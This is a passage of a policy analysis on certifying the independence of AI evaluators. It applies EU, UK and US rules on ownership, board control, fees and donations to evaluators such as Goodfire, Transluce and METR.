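| Single undertaking | Holding company and evaluator are one undertaking, without the lab | All three are one undertaking |

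The ownership control assessment gives the least definite answer in the middle column, but the most useful one for a certifier, because it considers how the other 70% of the holding company is divided, which the other rules mostly ignore. If one person owns all of that 70%, that person runs the holding company and the lab is an ordinary minority investor. If hundreds of small shareholders own it and few of them vote, the lab may well run the holding company, and through it the evaluator.

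The calculation for small and medium-sized enterprises helps an official judge whether the evaluator may have access to a large company's resources, but it doesn't show a certifier whether the lab can influence a report. If the lab has 4,000 employees, counting 30% of them adds 1,200 to the evaluator's headcount. That puts the evaluator far over the limit of 250, even if it has only 20 employees of its own.

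The calculation also changes abruptly at the 50% line. If the holding company owned 49% of the evaluator instead of 60%, it would normally be a partner, and the lab would be a partner of a partner. Officials ignore partners of partners, to avoid what the guide calls "complicated and endless calculations". They would therefore leave the lab out of the calculation, although its share of the profits would have fallen only from 18% to 14.7%.

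Less formal arrangements with the founder are harder to classify. Suppose the lab and the founder have agreed to vote together but must first settle on a common position, so neither can direct the other. The lab doesn't control a majority *alone*, so this agreement doesn't link it to the evaluator. In the ownership control assessment, however, shared control is enough. For example, Tsocheva treats a non-EU shareholder as having control when a strategic decision needs the approval of both that shareholder and an EU shareholder.

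The founder might also vote with the lab every time without any agreement to do so. *HaTeFo* would not automatically apply, because it concerns people who connect two firms, and here the lab itself owns the shares. It could apply if the founder and the people who run the lab were working together to steer both companies. Otherwise the certifier would need the broader test of control in fact, and would have to check the minutes to see how the founder has voted and whether the founder and the lab ever disagreed.

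A certifier should follow control up the chain of ownership and record the share of profits separately. An 18% interest that carries no power may still matter, because the lab gains when the evaluator does well, but the certifier shouldn't describe it as 18% of control.

### Goodfire and ownership by a competitor

Goodfire is a start-up that studies how AI models work internally. Its *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic as one of the investors in the April 2025 funding round, which the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, therefore has a stake in a company that will assess OpenAI.

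Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is probably very small. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* put its investment at $1 million. Goodfire raised $50 million in that round and must have been worth more than that afterward, so $1 million would have bought less than 2% of the company. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company and diluted the earlier ones. Anthropic would now own less than 1.8%, unless it has bought more shares.

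A stake of this size is below every percentage threshold in the EU rules, and nothing public shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. But investors in start-ups often have the right to buy more shares in later rounds, and some have rights to information or a say in certain decisions. The certifier would need to see the shareholders' agreement to check whether Anthropic has any of these rights. It should also check which of Goodfire's other investors own large stakes in labs, because venture capital firms often invest in several AI companies.

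Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses Goodfire to criticise AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the system provider, meaning the lab under evaluation, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It does not expressly bar control by a competitor, so under this section alone Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. Section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shares in it, so Goodfire would have to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has it. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

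Disclosure seems a sensible rule for small stakes. A ban on all shareholdings by competitors would exclude Goodfire because of an investment that probably gives Anthropic little say in its work, and there are few qualified evaluators to replace it. But disclosure is not enough where a competitor has control. A rival that controlled the evaluator could push for a harsh report. It could also learn confidential information about the models of the lab being evaluated, which is a particular concern when the evaluator is embedded.

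Another weakness of Section 2.2 is that it covers only control that the lab *exercised*, while the ownership control assessment covers control that an owner could exercise. A lab could own 80% of an evaluator, not interfere during one evaluation, and argue that it had met the condition. A certifier should instead ask whether any frontier lab *could* control the evaluator, including labs the evaluator isn't assessing.

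Bak-Coleman points to a practice in medicine that could help when a company has ties to an evaluator but doesn't control it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one covered by the guideline the panel is writing. A member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator in which a competitor has a modest stake could run tests and hand over its evidence, while another organisation decided the overall risk rating.

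### Evaluators without shareholders

The ownership control assessment is meant to identify the natural persons at the top of the ownership chain. Tracing shares works for companies like Goodfire, but not for many non-profits, because they have no shares and nobody owns them as shareholders own a company.

Some non-profits are associations whose members vote. The definition of linked enterprises covers members' votes as well as shareholders' votes, so a certifier can trace members much as it traces shareholders. If labs or their subsidiaries made up most of an association's members, the certifier would find them. A foundation whose trustees choose their own successors has no shareholders or members to trace.

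State-aid law may not cover a non-profit evaluator. It applies to enterprises, which are entities engaged in economic activity, whatever their legal form. According to the European Commission, activities paid for only by grants or donations don't count as economic activity. An evaluator funded only by donations could therefore fall outside the definition until it starts charging for tests, and whether it meets the definition has little to do with how independent it is.

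The European Commission's training slides, *De Minimis Aid*, describe another rule that would be risky to copy. Under one of the other regulations on small subsidies, enterprises don't count as a single undertaking merely because each has a direct link to the same non-profit. If a foundation controlled a lab and also had the right to choose an evaluator's trustees, a certifier who adopted this exception would ignore the most important fact about the evaluator, which is its link to the lab through the foundation.

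Many non-profits own companies, for example to sell services. The certifier can trace such a company's shares only as far as the non-profit. When there are no shares or members' votes left to trace, the certifier should record that the ownership test doesn't apply, not that the evaluator has passed, because a lab that owns nothing might still have the right to appoint three of the non-profit's five trustees.

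## Board seats, vetoes and the power to appoint

A lab can have a large influence on who runs an evaluator and what it spends without owning any part of it. Suppose a lab is the largest funder of a non-profit evaluator with five directors. The grant agreement lets the lab name two of them, and the board needs the lab's approval for each year's budget. The other three directors choose their own successors, and the board decides by simple majority. Those three can outvote the lab's two, but they can't adopt a budget that the lab rejects.

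Whether the lab controls this evaluator depends on the field of law. Some fields treat the power to block important decisions as control, while others require the power to make them. Some officials only have to find that the power exists, while others must also show that somebody used it.

### Where to find the lab's rights

An evaluator's statutes, which American non-profits usually call by-laws, set out who appoints and removes directors, how many must attend a meeting and what majority each decision needs. The majority matters as much as the number of seats. If the budget needs four votes out of five, a lab with two seats can block it, even if the statutes don't mention a veto.

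Grant agreements can contain vetoes that the statutes don't mention. They may require the funder's approval for the budget, the choice of a new chief executive or any change to the research plan. Funders and evaluators can also sign side letters, which are separate, often confidential agreements that add to the main contract. A side letter might let the lab place a non-voting observer on the board or commit the evaluator to consulting the lab before hiring a director. A certifier that has only the grant agreement may not know that a side letter exists, so it should have both parties confirm in writing that they have handed over all their agreements with each other.

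Board minutes show how people use these rights. The certifier can look for votes in which the other three directors overruled the lab's two, and for changes to the budget after the lab saw it. Minutes that record no disagreement are hard to interpret, because the directors may have agreed with the lab or may have dropped anything it would dislike before the meeting. Earlier drafts of the budget would help the certifier tell which happened.

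### Decisive influence in EU merger control

Article 3(2) of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004) defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence through rights, contracts or any other means. The *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) explains how officials apply this definition. A party can have control without having used this influence, but the possibility of using it must be effective.

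A company has *sole control* of another organization if it alone can exercise decisive influence over it, usually because it holds a majority of the votes. A minority shareholder can also have sole control through special rights, such as the right to appoint more than half of the board. By the same reasoning, a lab that could appoint three of a non-profit's five directors would control the non-profit without holding any shares.

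A minority shareholder can also have sole control in practice if turnout is low enough for it to win votes regularly. The Commission looks at attendance and at whether the other shareholders are widely scattered, have economic or family links to the largest shareholder, and care about the company's strategy or only about their returns. The method also works for the voting members of a non-profit association.

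*Negative control* is the power to block strategic decisions without the power to impose them. Typically, the holder either owns 50% of a company while several others share the rest, or is the only shareholder large enough to block decisions that need more than a simple majority. The European Commission treats this as a form of sole control because the holder can create a deadlock and so has decisive influence over the company.

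*Joint control* exists when at least two parties can each block strategic decisions and therefore have to agree. The clearest case is a joint venture in which two companies each hold half the votes. Joint control normally doesn't exist if different groups of minority shareholders can form a majority from one decision to the next, because no particular shareholder's agreement is needed.

This last rule would be risky for a certifier to copy. Suppose three competing labs fund an evaluator together, and each names one of its five directors. Any three directors can form a majority, so no lab can block a decision alone. The labs might disagree about most things but still all prefer a less demanding set of tests. Merger officials recognise that some shareholders have such strong common interests that they would not vote against each other, but they find this only very exceptionally, and a shared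 interest in a good return on investment isn't enough. A certifier should be more willing to count the labs' directors together, because it wants to know whether the evaluator is independent of the companies it tests, including when those companies agree.

It should also be careful with the phrase "independent director". Under the notice, a rule that some board members must be independent, or can't work for the parent company, doesn't rule out control if the shareholders still decide who sits on the board. A lab could fill three of five seats with professors who have never worked for it, but it would still have chosen them and might be able to replace them.

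Control can also arise by accident, for example when one shareholder's exit makes another more powerful. If one of the three other directors of the evaluator described above resigned, the lab's two directors would have half the votes until the board filled the seat, and could block every decision that needs a majority.

### Which vetoes matter

Investors commonly ask for vetoes to protect their money, and most of these don't give them control. A minority shareholder may be able to stop a company from changing its statutes, raising or reducing its capital, or winding itself up, and the European Commission treats such vetoes as normal protections. A veto contributes to control if it affects how the company runs its business, and a single veto can be enough to give control if it covers something important.

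The right-hand column of the table applies this distinction to evaluators.

| Veto over | Treatment in EU merger control | What it could mean at an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing senior managers | Very important, and usually gives decisive influence | The lab can keep out a director it considers hostile |
| The annual budget | Very important, because the budget sets the limits of what the company can do | The lab can hold up money for a line of testing |
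| A detailed business plan | Can be enough alone | The lab can reject next year's testing programme |
| A general statement of aims | One factor among several | The lab can object to the mission but not to particular tests |
| Investments | Depends on the amount and the market; a veto over only extremely large ones is closer to normal protection | A veto over buying compute matters more than one over buying an office |
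| Technology, where it is central to the business | Can support a finding of joint control | The lab can block a testing method |
| Changes to the statutes, changes to capital, or winding up | Normal protection of an investor | Usually harmless, unless the evaluator has to amend its statutes to remove the lab's other rights |

Merger law has no category for a veto over tests, but officials can take account of rights over decisions that are especially important in a company's own market, and the notice lists the choice of technology as an example. A certifier could reasonably treat testing methods in the same way. The analogy is weaker for a veto over publishing one particular report, because merger officials do not normally treat that kind of decision as strategic.

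How much control a budget veto gives also depends on what the funder has to approve. A funder that approves only the spending of its own grant is mostly making sure that the money goes to the agreed project. A funder that approves the evaluator's whole budget can also stop work that somebody else is paying for. For example, if a foundation offered the evaluator money to test whether the lab's models can help people make biological weapons, the lab, as a funder with this veto, could block the project by refusing to approve a budget that includes it. The distinction matters less if the lab's grant is nearly all of the evaluator's income.

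EU merger officials would probably find that the lab in this section's example has negative control if its approval covers the whole budget. But EU merger rules cover only lasting changes of control, so they might not apply to a two-year grant agreement, even though the lab could use it to block two budgets. A certifier should ignore this limit, just as it should drop the condition on duration in the EU's ownership declaration.

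### Material influence in UK merger control

UK merger officials can step in at a lower level. Section 26 of the Enterprise Act 2002, in *Part 3 Mergers*, covers anyone who can "control or materially to influence" the policy of a company without having a controlling interest in it. The CMA, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, distinguishes three levels in its merger guidance of December 2025:

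- A controlling interest generally means more than 50% of the votes.
- De facto control is the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority of the votes.
- Material influence is the ability to affect that policy materially without determining it.

The CMA uses "policy" to mean much the same strategic decisions that EU merger officials consider. As in EU law, nobody has to show that the holder has used its influence. A non-profit's activities can count as a business under these rules, so charitable status would not exempt an evaluator from them.

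For shareholdings, the CMA uses 25% and 15% as guides. A company's most important decisions often need a special resolution, which requires 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block them. Below 25%, a shareholding is unlikely to give material influence without other factors, and the CMA has rarely found that one of less than 15% did. It also looks at what happens in practice. If shareholders with only 80% of the votes usually take part, the number needed to block a special resolution falls:

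0.25 × 80% = 20%

A shareholder with 21% could then normally block one, although it is under the 25% guide.

These guides don't work well for non-profits. Many British charities are companies without shares, whose members vote on special resolutions much as shareholders do. But a charity needs special resolutions mostly to change its constitution, and its board adopts budgets and research plans without them. A lab with 30% of the members' votes may have less influence on testing than a lab with no votes but two directors on the board.

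The CMA's approach to boards is therefore more helpful. The CMA considers how many members a party can appoint, what the board decides, and how much the party knows about the industry. The right to appoint one director or observer is unlikely to give a party material influence unless the party also has a material shareholding or some other tie, such as a financial agreement that makes the company dependent on it. A right to appoint directors counts even if the holder has never used it.

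Expertise could matter a great deal at an evaluator, because a director from a lab may know more about frontier models than anyone else on the board, and the others may defer to that director on technical questions. The CMA also considers whether a company would be less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects conflict with the investor. People have a similar fear about evaluators, that staff might quietly drop a test they expect the lab to resent. This is hard to prove, since a dropped test leaves little trace unless somebody wrote down why.

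With two of five directors, a veto over the whole budget and most of the funding, the lab in the example would very probably have material influence, and might have it even without the veto. The CMA has looked at similar combinations of money and practical dependence in partnerships between AI companies.

#### Proposals to change the UK test

The flexibility of material influence makes it hard for businesses to predict which deals the CMA can review. In January 2026 the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed a closed list of factors for both material influence and de facto control:

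- shareholdings or voting rights above a threshold, for example 15%, or smaller ones in combination with other factors
- seats on the board, or rights to appoint people to it
- special voting rights, or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

Ministers would be able to amend the list later. Norton Rose Fulbright (2026) reports that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included a Competition Reform Bill. According to Osborne Clarke, several proposals in the consultation, including changes to how the CMA takes decisions, received highly critical feedback. At the end of October the UK government was still analysing the responses and had not published an outcome.

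The proposed list would still cover the lab in the example, through its board seats, its veto and its grant. But the list does not separately include expertise or a company's wish to avoid conflict with an investor. Businesses may need a closed list so they can tell whether a deal is at risk before they sign it. A certifier can use the five factors as a checklist, but it should keep the right to consider anything else it finds.

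### Having power and using it

Merger officials have to predict what will happen after a merger, so it makes sense for them to look at what an owner could do. Officials who want to punish an owner, or hold a government responsible for a payment, are judging past events and need evidence of what the owner or government actually did.

The leading case on fines is *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (C-97/08 P), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2009. The Commission had fined Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, because its subsidiaries had taken part in a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The Court held that if a parent owns 100% of a subsidiary, the Commission can presume, without further evidence, that the parent actually exercises decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary decides for itself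 how to act on the market, but parents have rarely managed this.

In 2021, in *Goldman Sachs v Commission* (C-595/18 P), the Court extended the presumption to a parent that has all the voting rights but not all the shares. Funds run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs had bought Prysmian, a power cable maker that belonged to a cartel. For part of the period, the funds held about 84% to 91% of the shares but could cast all the votes. The Court rejected Goldman's argument that it was only a financial investor.

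The Commission also had evidence of what Goldman did at Prysmian, and it needed that evidence for the period after Goldman sold shares to the public. Goldman could appoint directors and propose their removal, its people sat on a strategy committee, and it received regular reports on the business. A certifier could look for the same kinds of evidence when a lab describes itself as a passive funder. The presumption would help less often, because an evaluator whose votes all belong to a lab should fail the first ownership check.

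State-aid law is stricter about evidence. Stardust Marine was a French pleasure-boat company that received loans and capital from subsidiaries of Crédit Lyonnais, a bank that the French state then controlled. The Commission decided that this support was state aid, but the Court annulled the decision in 2002 in *France v Commission* (C-482/99). The Court accepted that the state could control the bank and direct its use of money, but held that this didn't make the state responsible for every loan. The Commission had to show that public authorities were involved in some way in the decision to support Stardust.

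The Court allowed officials to infer the state's involvement in a company's decision from the circumstances. Requiring a written order from a minister would have made the rule almost impossible to apply. Relevant circumstances include whether the company could take the decision without considering what the authorities wanted, how closely the authorities supervised its management, and the company's legal status and place in the public administration.

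A certifier that followed merger law would only have to prove that the lab can name the evaluator's directors or block its budget, and the evaluator's statutes and grant agreement would be enough evidence. Under the *Akzo* presumption, the certifier would have to prove that the lab has all the votes, and the evaluator could then try to show that it acts independently. A certifier that followed *Stardust Marine* would have to connect the lab to a particular decision, such as dropping a test. The evidence might be an email in which the lab objected to the test, followed by a budget that left the test out.

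The *Stardust Marine* approach is fairer to an evaluator whose funder never interferes. But a new evaluator has no past decisions to examine, and an established one may have avoided conflict so carefully that the lab never had to object. So a certifier should use the merger approach to decide whether to grant a certificate. It should look for actual involvement before it later accuses a lab of interfering in an evaluation, since the accusation is about something the lab did.

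### Power held "by contract, or otherwise"

In US securities law, Rule 12b-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines control broadly as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. The power can be indirect, and being able to cause somebody else to direct the company is enough.

The rule has no percentage threshold, so officials and companies have to look at all the facts. This suits non-profits, because a lab could control one through a grant agreement or long-standing habits of deference. But two careful people can reach different conclusions from the same documents.

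A veto is harder to classify under Rule 12b-2 than in EU merger control. The lab in the example can stop the board from adopting a budget, but that may not count as directing policy. The answer might depend on how the lab uses its veto. If it only approves or rejects the budget as a whole, the board still sets the policy. The lab comes much closer to directing the evaluator if it sends the budget back each year with instructions and the board follows them.

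### Counting directors in US merger filings

American companies planning a large merger may have to notify the government before completing it. The rules for these filings set a much more mechanical test of control in 16 CFR 801.1(b). According to the text on Chan Robles, an online law library, a person controls a corporation by holding at least 50% of its voting securities or by having the contractual power "presently to designate 50 percent or more of the directors". The rule on directors expressly includes non-profit corporations.

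Half is enough, so a lab that can name three of six directors controls the evaluator even though those three can't win a vote on their own. The word "presently" excludes some conditional rights. A lab that could name three of five directors only after the evaluator missed a deadline would not have control until the deadline was missed. A certifier should still record the right, because the director who runs the evaluator will know about it.

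The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) informally answers companies' questions about these rules. In one case, a corporation had no voting securities, and its remaining directors filled any vacancy by majority vote. FTC staff advised that nobody controlled it. The same would be true of a non-profit evaluator whose directors all choose their own successors, however much money it gets from a lab.

An appointment right can give control whether it is in a contract or in the by-laws. According to the FTC (2007), a couple who were a non-profit's only members controlled it because the by-laws let them designate replacements. Appointment rights can also combine with votes to give control. The FTC (1999) agreed that a man controlled a corporation because he held a third of its voting securities and could designate a third of its directors.

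FTC staff considered a board very similar to the evaluator's, in which two shareholders could each designate two of five directors and had to agree on the fifth. Staff confirmed that neither shareholder could designate half the board, because each could veto the other's choice for the fifth seat. An evaluator could use the same arrangement with its lab, which would name two directors, while the other two would need its agreement on the fifth. The filing rules would still not treat the lab as controlling the evaluator, even though nobody could become the deciding vote on the board without the lab's consent.

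Other arrangements are harder to classify. Lawyers for two tax-exempt corporations asked the FTC about a company that could not nominate another's directors but could approve the nominees and remove them once in office. Another question to the FTC concerned a non-profit whose by-laws required most of its directors to sit on the board of a second non-profit. A certifier should treat both arrangements as appointment rights. A lab that can repeatedly reject nominees and dismiss directors has most of the power it would have if it named them. For the two non-profits, the certifier needs to find out who chooses the second board.

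### Where the tests disagree about the evaluator

The table shows how the tests would probably apply to the original example and two variations. In the first column of answers, the lab names two of the five directors and the whole budget needs its approval. In the second, the lab has no veto, and in the third, it has no veto but names three directors.

| Test | Two directors and a budget veto | Two directors, no veto | Three directors, no veto |
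|---|---|---|---|
| EU merger control | Negative control, if the rights last long enough | No control, unless strategic decisions need four votes | Sole control |
| UK merger control | Material influence very likely | Material influence possible, given the funding | De facto control likely |
| EU fines (*Akzo*, *Goldman Sachs*) | No presumption; officials must prove actual influence | Same | Same, though the appointments would be strong evidence |
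| EU state aid (*Stardust Marine*) | Officials must show the lab's involvement in the decision at issue | Same | Same |
| SEC Rule 12b-2 | Uncertain | Unlikely from these facts alone | Likely |
| US merger filings | No control (40% of directors) | No control (40%) | Control (60%) |

The US filing rule counts only directors, so the budget veto doesn't change the result. This works well for filings because companies can quickly work out whether they need to notify a deal, and the government can still investigate deals that nobody had to notify. A certifier who copied the rule could not undo a mistake for readers who had already relied on the certificate. The rule would also be easy to get around, since a lab could keep to two of an evaluator's five board seats and put the rest of its power into the grant agreement.

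The EU's concept of negative control fits the original example best. The lab has a power over the evaluator that no other outsider has, and the board can't override it by voting. The UK test would cover the lab too, along with many weaker relationships. If the certifier refused every evaluator over which some lab might have material influence, it could end up with very few to choose from. It could instead treat control as a reason to refuse a certificate and material influence as a reason to investigate further.

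The certifier should also check what happens if the lab does not approve the budget. Some statutes might let the previous year's budget continue until the parties agree, so that the evaluator can keep paying its staff and running its existing tests. The lab could then block new work but not stop existing work, so its veto would be much weaker than it looks. If the grant agreement also lets the lab suspend payments while the budget is in dispute, this fallback gives the evaluator very little protection.

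## Money: fees, grants and donors with stakes in a lab

A funder can influence an evaluator without a board seat or a veto. If a lab pays most of an evaluator's salaries and can stop at any time, the staff will keep this in mind when they write about the lab. Merger officials treat heavy funding as one factor among several, accounting standards treat it as a sign that one organisation may control another, and the rules for financial auditors address it directly.

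A lab may pay an evaluator a fee for testing. The evaluator may also receive gifts from the lab's employees, or grants from a foundation whose donors own shares in the lab. These employees and donors gain when the lab does well, but the lab controls only the fee. A certifier who added all this money together would therefore overstate the lab's power over the evaluator. Counting only the fee, however, could leave out most of the money that comes from those with a financial interest in the lab's success.

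### Measuring dependence

A hypothetical non-profit evaluator spends $9.6 million a year and has $3.8 million in reserves. Its income is $10 million, and most of it has some connection to one lab.

| Source of income | Amount per year | Share | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing fee from the lab | $1 million | 10% | The lab |
| Gifts from the lab's employees | $3 million | 30% | Each employee |
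| Grant from a foundation whose main donor owns shares in the lab | $4 million | 40% | The foundation |
| Government grants and unconnected donors | $2 million | 20% | Nobody connected to the lab |

The evaluator depends on the lab for 10%, 40% or 80% of its funding, depending on what the certifier counts. The lab can withdraw only the 10% on its own. The other 70% included in the highest figure could still shrink if the lab's shares fell, or if the donors disliked what the evaluator published about the lab. The certifier should report the three figures separately.

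Percentages don't show how long an evaluator could survive without the money. If the lab cancelled its contract, this evaluator would lose $0.6 million a year and could cover the gap from its reserves for more than six years. If the employees and the foundation stopped giving too, it would have only $2 million a year coming in:

$3.8 million ÷ ($9.6 million − $2 million) = 0.5 years

Six months is not long to replace 80% of an income, and the director would probably start worrying about it well before publishing a harsh report.

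Grants can make a single year's figures misleading. An evaluator may record a three-year, $9 million grant from a foundation as income in the first year, and so seem to depend almost entirely on the foundation that year and not at all in the next two. A certifier should spread each grant over the years it covers. It should also count the value of any free compute as funding, because the compute replaces money the evaluator would otherwise have to raise.

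### Fees from the lab under evaluation

Some evaluators already sell services to labs. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and runs the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, discloses on its *Support us* page that it has worked for OpenAI on the benchmark and evaluated models for Google DeepMind. The page may omit engagements under $30,000. The disclosure is useful, but a certifier would also need to know how much the labs paid.

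The best-known limit on such fees comes from financial auditing. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) covers firms that audit "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. If one of these clients provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. The firm and the committee must discuss the threats to the firm's independence and how the firm is addressing them. The committee also considers whether another auditor should review the work before the audit report is issued.

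If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides on "objective grounds" whether the firm may continue for at most two more years. Jaceczko (2026), in *Limit on audit firm fees according to EU Regulation No. 537/2014*, argues that these grounds must be temporary and verifiable by outsiders. Management's preference for its current auditor would not be enough. The UK's version of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) keeps the 15% threshold and the two-year limit.

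The 15% threshold triggers extra checks, but a firm can exceed it for several years before it has to give up the audit. That pace suits auditing company accounts better than evaluating AI. Under the same rule, a new evaluator could get all its income from one lab for nearly three years, and assess several generations of models, before the first check applied. A certifier should look at an evaluator's income over the past year and at the contracts it has already signed for the next one.

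It should also take over the audit committee's role. An audit committee is supposed to protect shareholders, who want reliable accounts. A lab's board may have less reason to want a critical safety report, so it shouldn't decide whether the evaluator has become too dependent on the lab.

The 15% figure would also be hard to meet in such a small market. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that few developers take part in outside assessments. If an evaluator's only clients were six labs that paid equal fees, each would provide 16.7% of its income, so it would need a seventh to get below 15%. A certifier could use 15% to decide when to ask for safeguards, but refusing everyone above that level would favour large consulting firms over specialists.

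Large firms can look more independent than they are. Suppose a consulting group has revenue of $60 billion, and its AI evaluation unit brings in $100 million, of which one lab pays $80 million. The lab provides 0.13% of the group's revenue but 80% of the unit's. The group would survive losing the lab as a client, but the unit's managers, who sign the reports, might lose their jobs.

For a non-profit, the certifier should compare a lab's fee with total income instead of total fees. The evaluator in the table has only one paying client, so the lab provides 100% of its fees but 10% of its income. The 10% figure better reflects what the evaluator would lose if the lab left.

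#### Selling other services to the same lab

Article 4 also limits what an auditor can earn from a client for other work. Once the firm has provided such services for three consecutive years, its fees for them can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. If a client paid €1 million, €1.2 million and €1.4 million for its audits, the average is €1.2 million and the cap is:

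0.70 × €1.2 million = €0.84 million

The cap keeps the audit from becoming a sideline that helps the firm win more profitable consulting work. The regulation also bans some services at any price, including designing a client's internal controls over financial information. The equivalent for an evaluator would be designing safety controls that it later has to assess.

According to Jaceczko, Poland's finance ministry applies the cap only to services that the audit firm itself provides, not to those from other firms in its network. Under such a rule, a consulting group could sell the evaluation through one company and much more lucrative advice through another, and the advice wouldn't count toward the cap. The certifier should instead count what the whole group earns from the lab.

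A consulting firm may earn far more by installing a lab's models for other companies than it earns from the lab. Neither percentage would include this money, because the lab doesn't pay it, but the firm could lose part of that business if it gave the lab a bad report. US rules help here because they also restrict business relationships between auditors and their clients. A certifier should ask how much of an applicant's revenue comes from selling or installing the products of any lab it evaluates.

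### Payment that depends on the findings

EU and US rules both ban contingent fees. A fee is contingent if the client owes nothing unless the auditor reaches a specified result, or if the amount depends on the result. The US ban, in Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, covers any service or product the auditor sells to the client, not only the audit. Fees can still vary with the complexity of the work, so an evaluator could charge more for a longer test.

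A fee that a lab pays only if its model passes is clearly contingent. A final instalment due when the lab "accepts" the report is harder to judge, because commercial contracts often include such terms. If the lab can refuse to accept a report whose conclusions it dislikes, the payment depends on the findings. The certifier should allow the instalment only if acceptance depends on things like whether the report covers the agreed scope and meets the deadline.

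Payments for each security flaw a tester finds are also contingent, although they reward criticism. They work well for finding flaws, but they would give an evaluator rating a lab's overall safety a reason to exaggerate problems. A certifier could allow them for narrow security tests and ban them for overall ratings.

These definitions don't cover an evaluator's hope of being hired again, which remains even when the fee is fixed. Longer contracts reduce this pressure, provided the lab can't end them early without a good reason.

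#### Shares as payment

Paying an evaluator in the lab's shares would have much the same effect as a contingent fee. Even if the number of shares were fixed, their value would depend partly on how the public and investors react to the evaluator's findings.

Under Rule 2-01, an auditor isn't independent if the firm has any direct investment in the client, however small. The same applies to investments held by people who work on the audit or supervise it, and by their spouses and dependents. Investments through a diversified fund are usually acceptable. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, is a little looser. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers as an organisation. At a minimum, it removes from an evaluation anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, directly or through a spouse or dependent, so someone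 with a small shareholding might be allowed to take part.

Under the SEC's rule, an auditor also loses its independence if the client has any direct investment in the audit firm. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, this rule would stop Goodfire from evaluating Anthropic as an independent body, even though the stake is probably below 2%. It wouldn't stop Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI, because OpenAI isn't the investor. A ban on such small stakes is easier to justify for a client's shareholding than for a competitor's, since the client can hire an evaluator it doesn't partly own.

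### Gifts from a lab's employees

In 2025, Transluce got 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, and none came from AI developers as organisations. It has never done a paid evaluation, although its policy allows this if it discloses the payment. A certifier who looked only for payments from labs would therefore miss the 38% of Transluce's revenue that came from employees of two labs.

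The 32% of Transluce's budget that came from Anthropic employees should not be treated as money from Anthropic itself. Employees decide what to do with their own money, and some may donate because they want tougher scrutiny of their employer. But they probably own shares or options in the company, so a report that hurt it could leave them poorer and less able to give. The certifier should find out how many donors there were and what jobs they had. If one senior executive gave the whole 32%, that person could cause Transluce serious trouble by stopping, whereas forty engineers who gave separately would be much less likely to stop together.

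Transluce counts donors as employees of an AI developer only if they worked there when they gave the money. Somebody who left Anthropic a month before donating and kept a large shareholding would not count, although the shares give that person the same financial interest as before. A certifier should ask about large donors' shares in AI developers as well as their employers.

METR's ban on gifts from lab employees is stricter than Transluce's policy and than one METR described earlier. In an undated post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from lab employees if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, the current ban also covers donations made at employees' direction, which matters because wealthy people often give through funds that are legally separate from them.

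A certifier would still have to check how METR applies the ban. METR recommends giving through Every.org, a donation platform that passes the money on in unrestricted batches, so the certifier should find out whether METR can identify the original donors.

An evaluator with other funders can more easily adopt a ban like METR's. METR lists more than a dozen funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. A new evaluator might be unable to hire anyone without gifts from lab employees. METR's old policy could be a reasonable temporary condition for such an evaluator, though a limit as high as 50% would be hard to defend when financial auditors need extra checks at 15%.

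### Foundations whose donors own shares in a lab

Philanthropic grants usually give an evaluator more freedom than fees do, but few organisations make them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that labs publish about their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outside the labs. The same outside evaluators appear in several labs' cards, and some get money from the developers they help evaluate.

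A mapping of AI evaluators' funding found that it came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. The mapping covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It shows that many evaluators rely on the same few funders, not that they rely on a lab. But if one of those funders owned a large stake in a lab, several evaluators would have the same conflict of interest, and a second opinion from another evaluator would be less reassuring.

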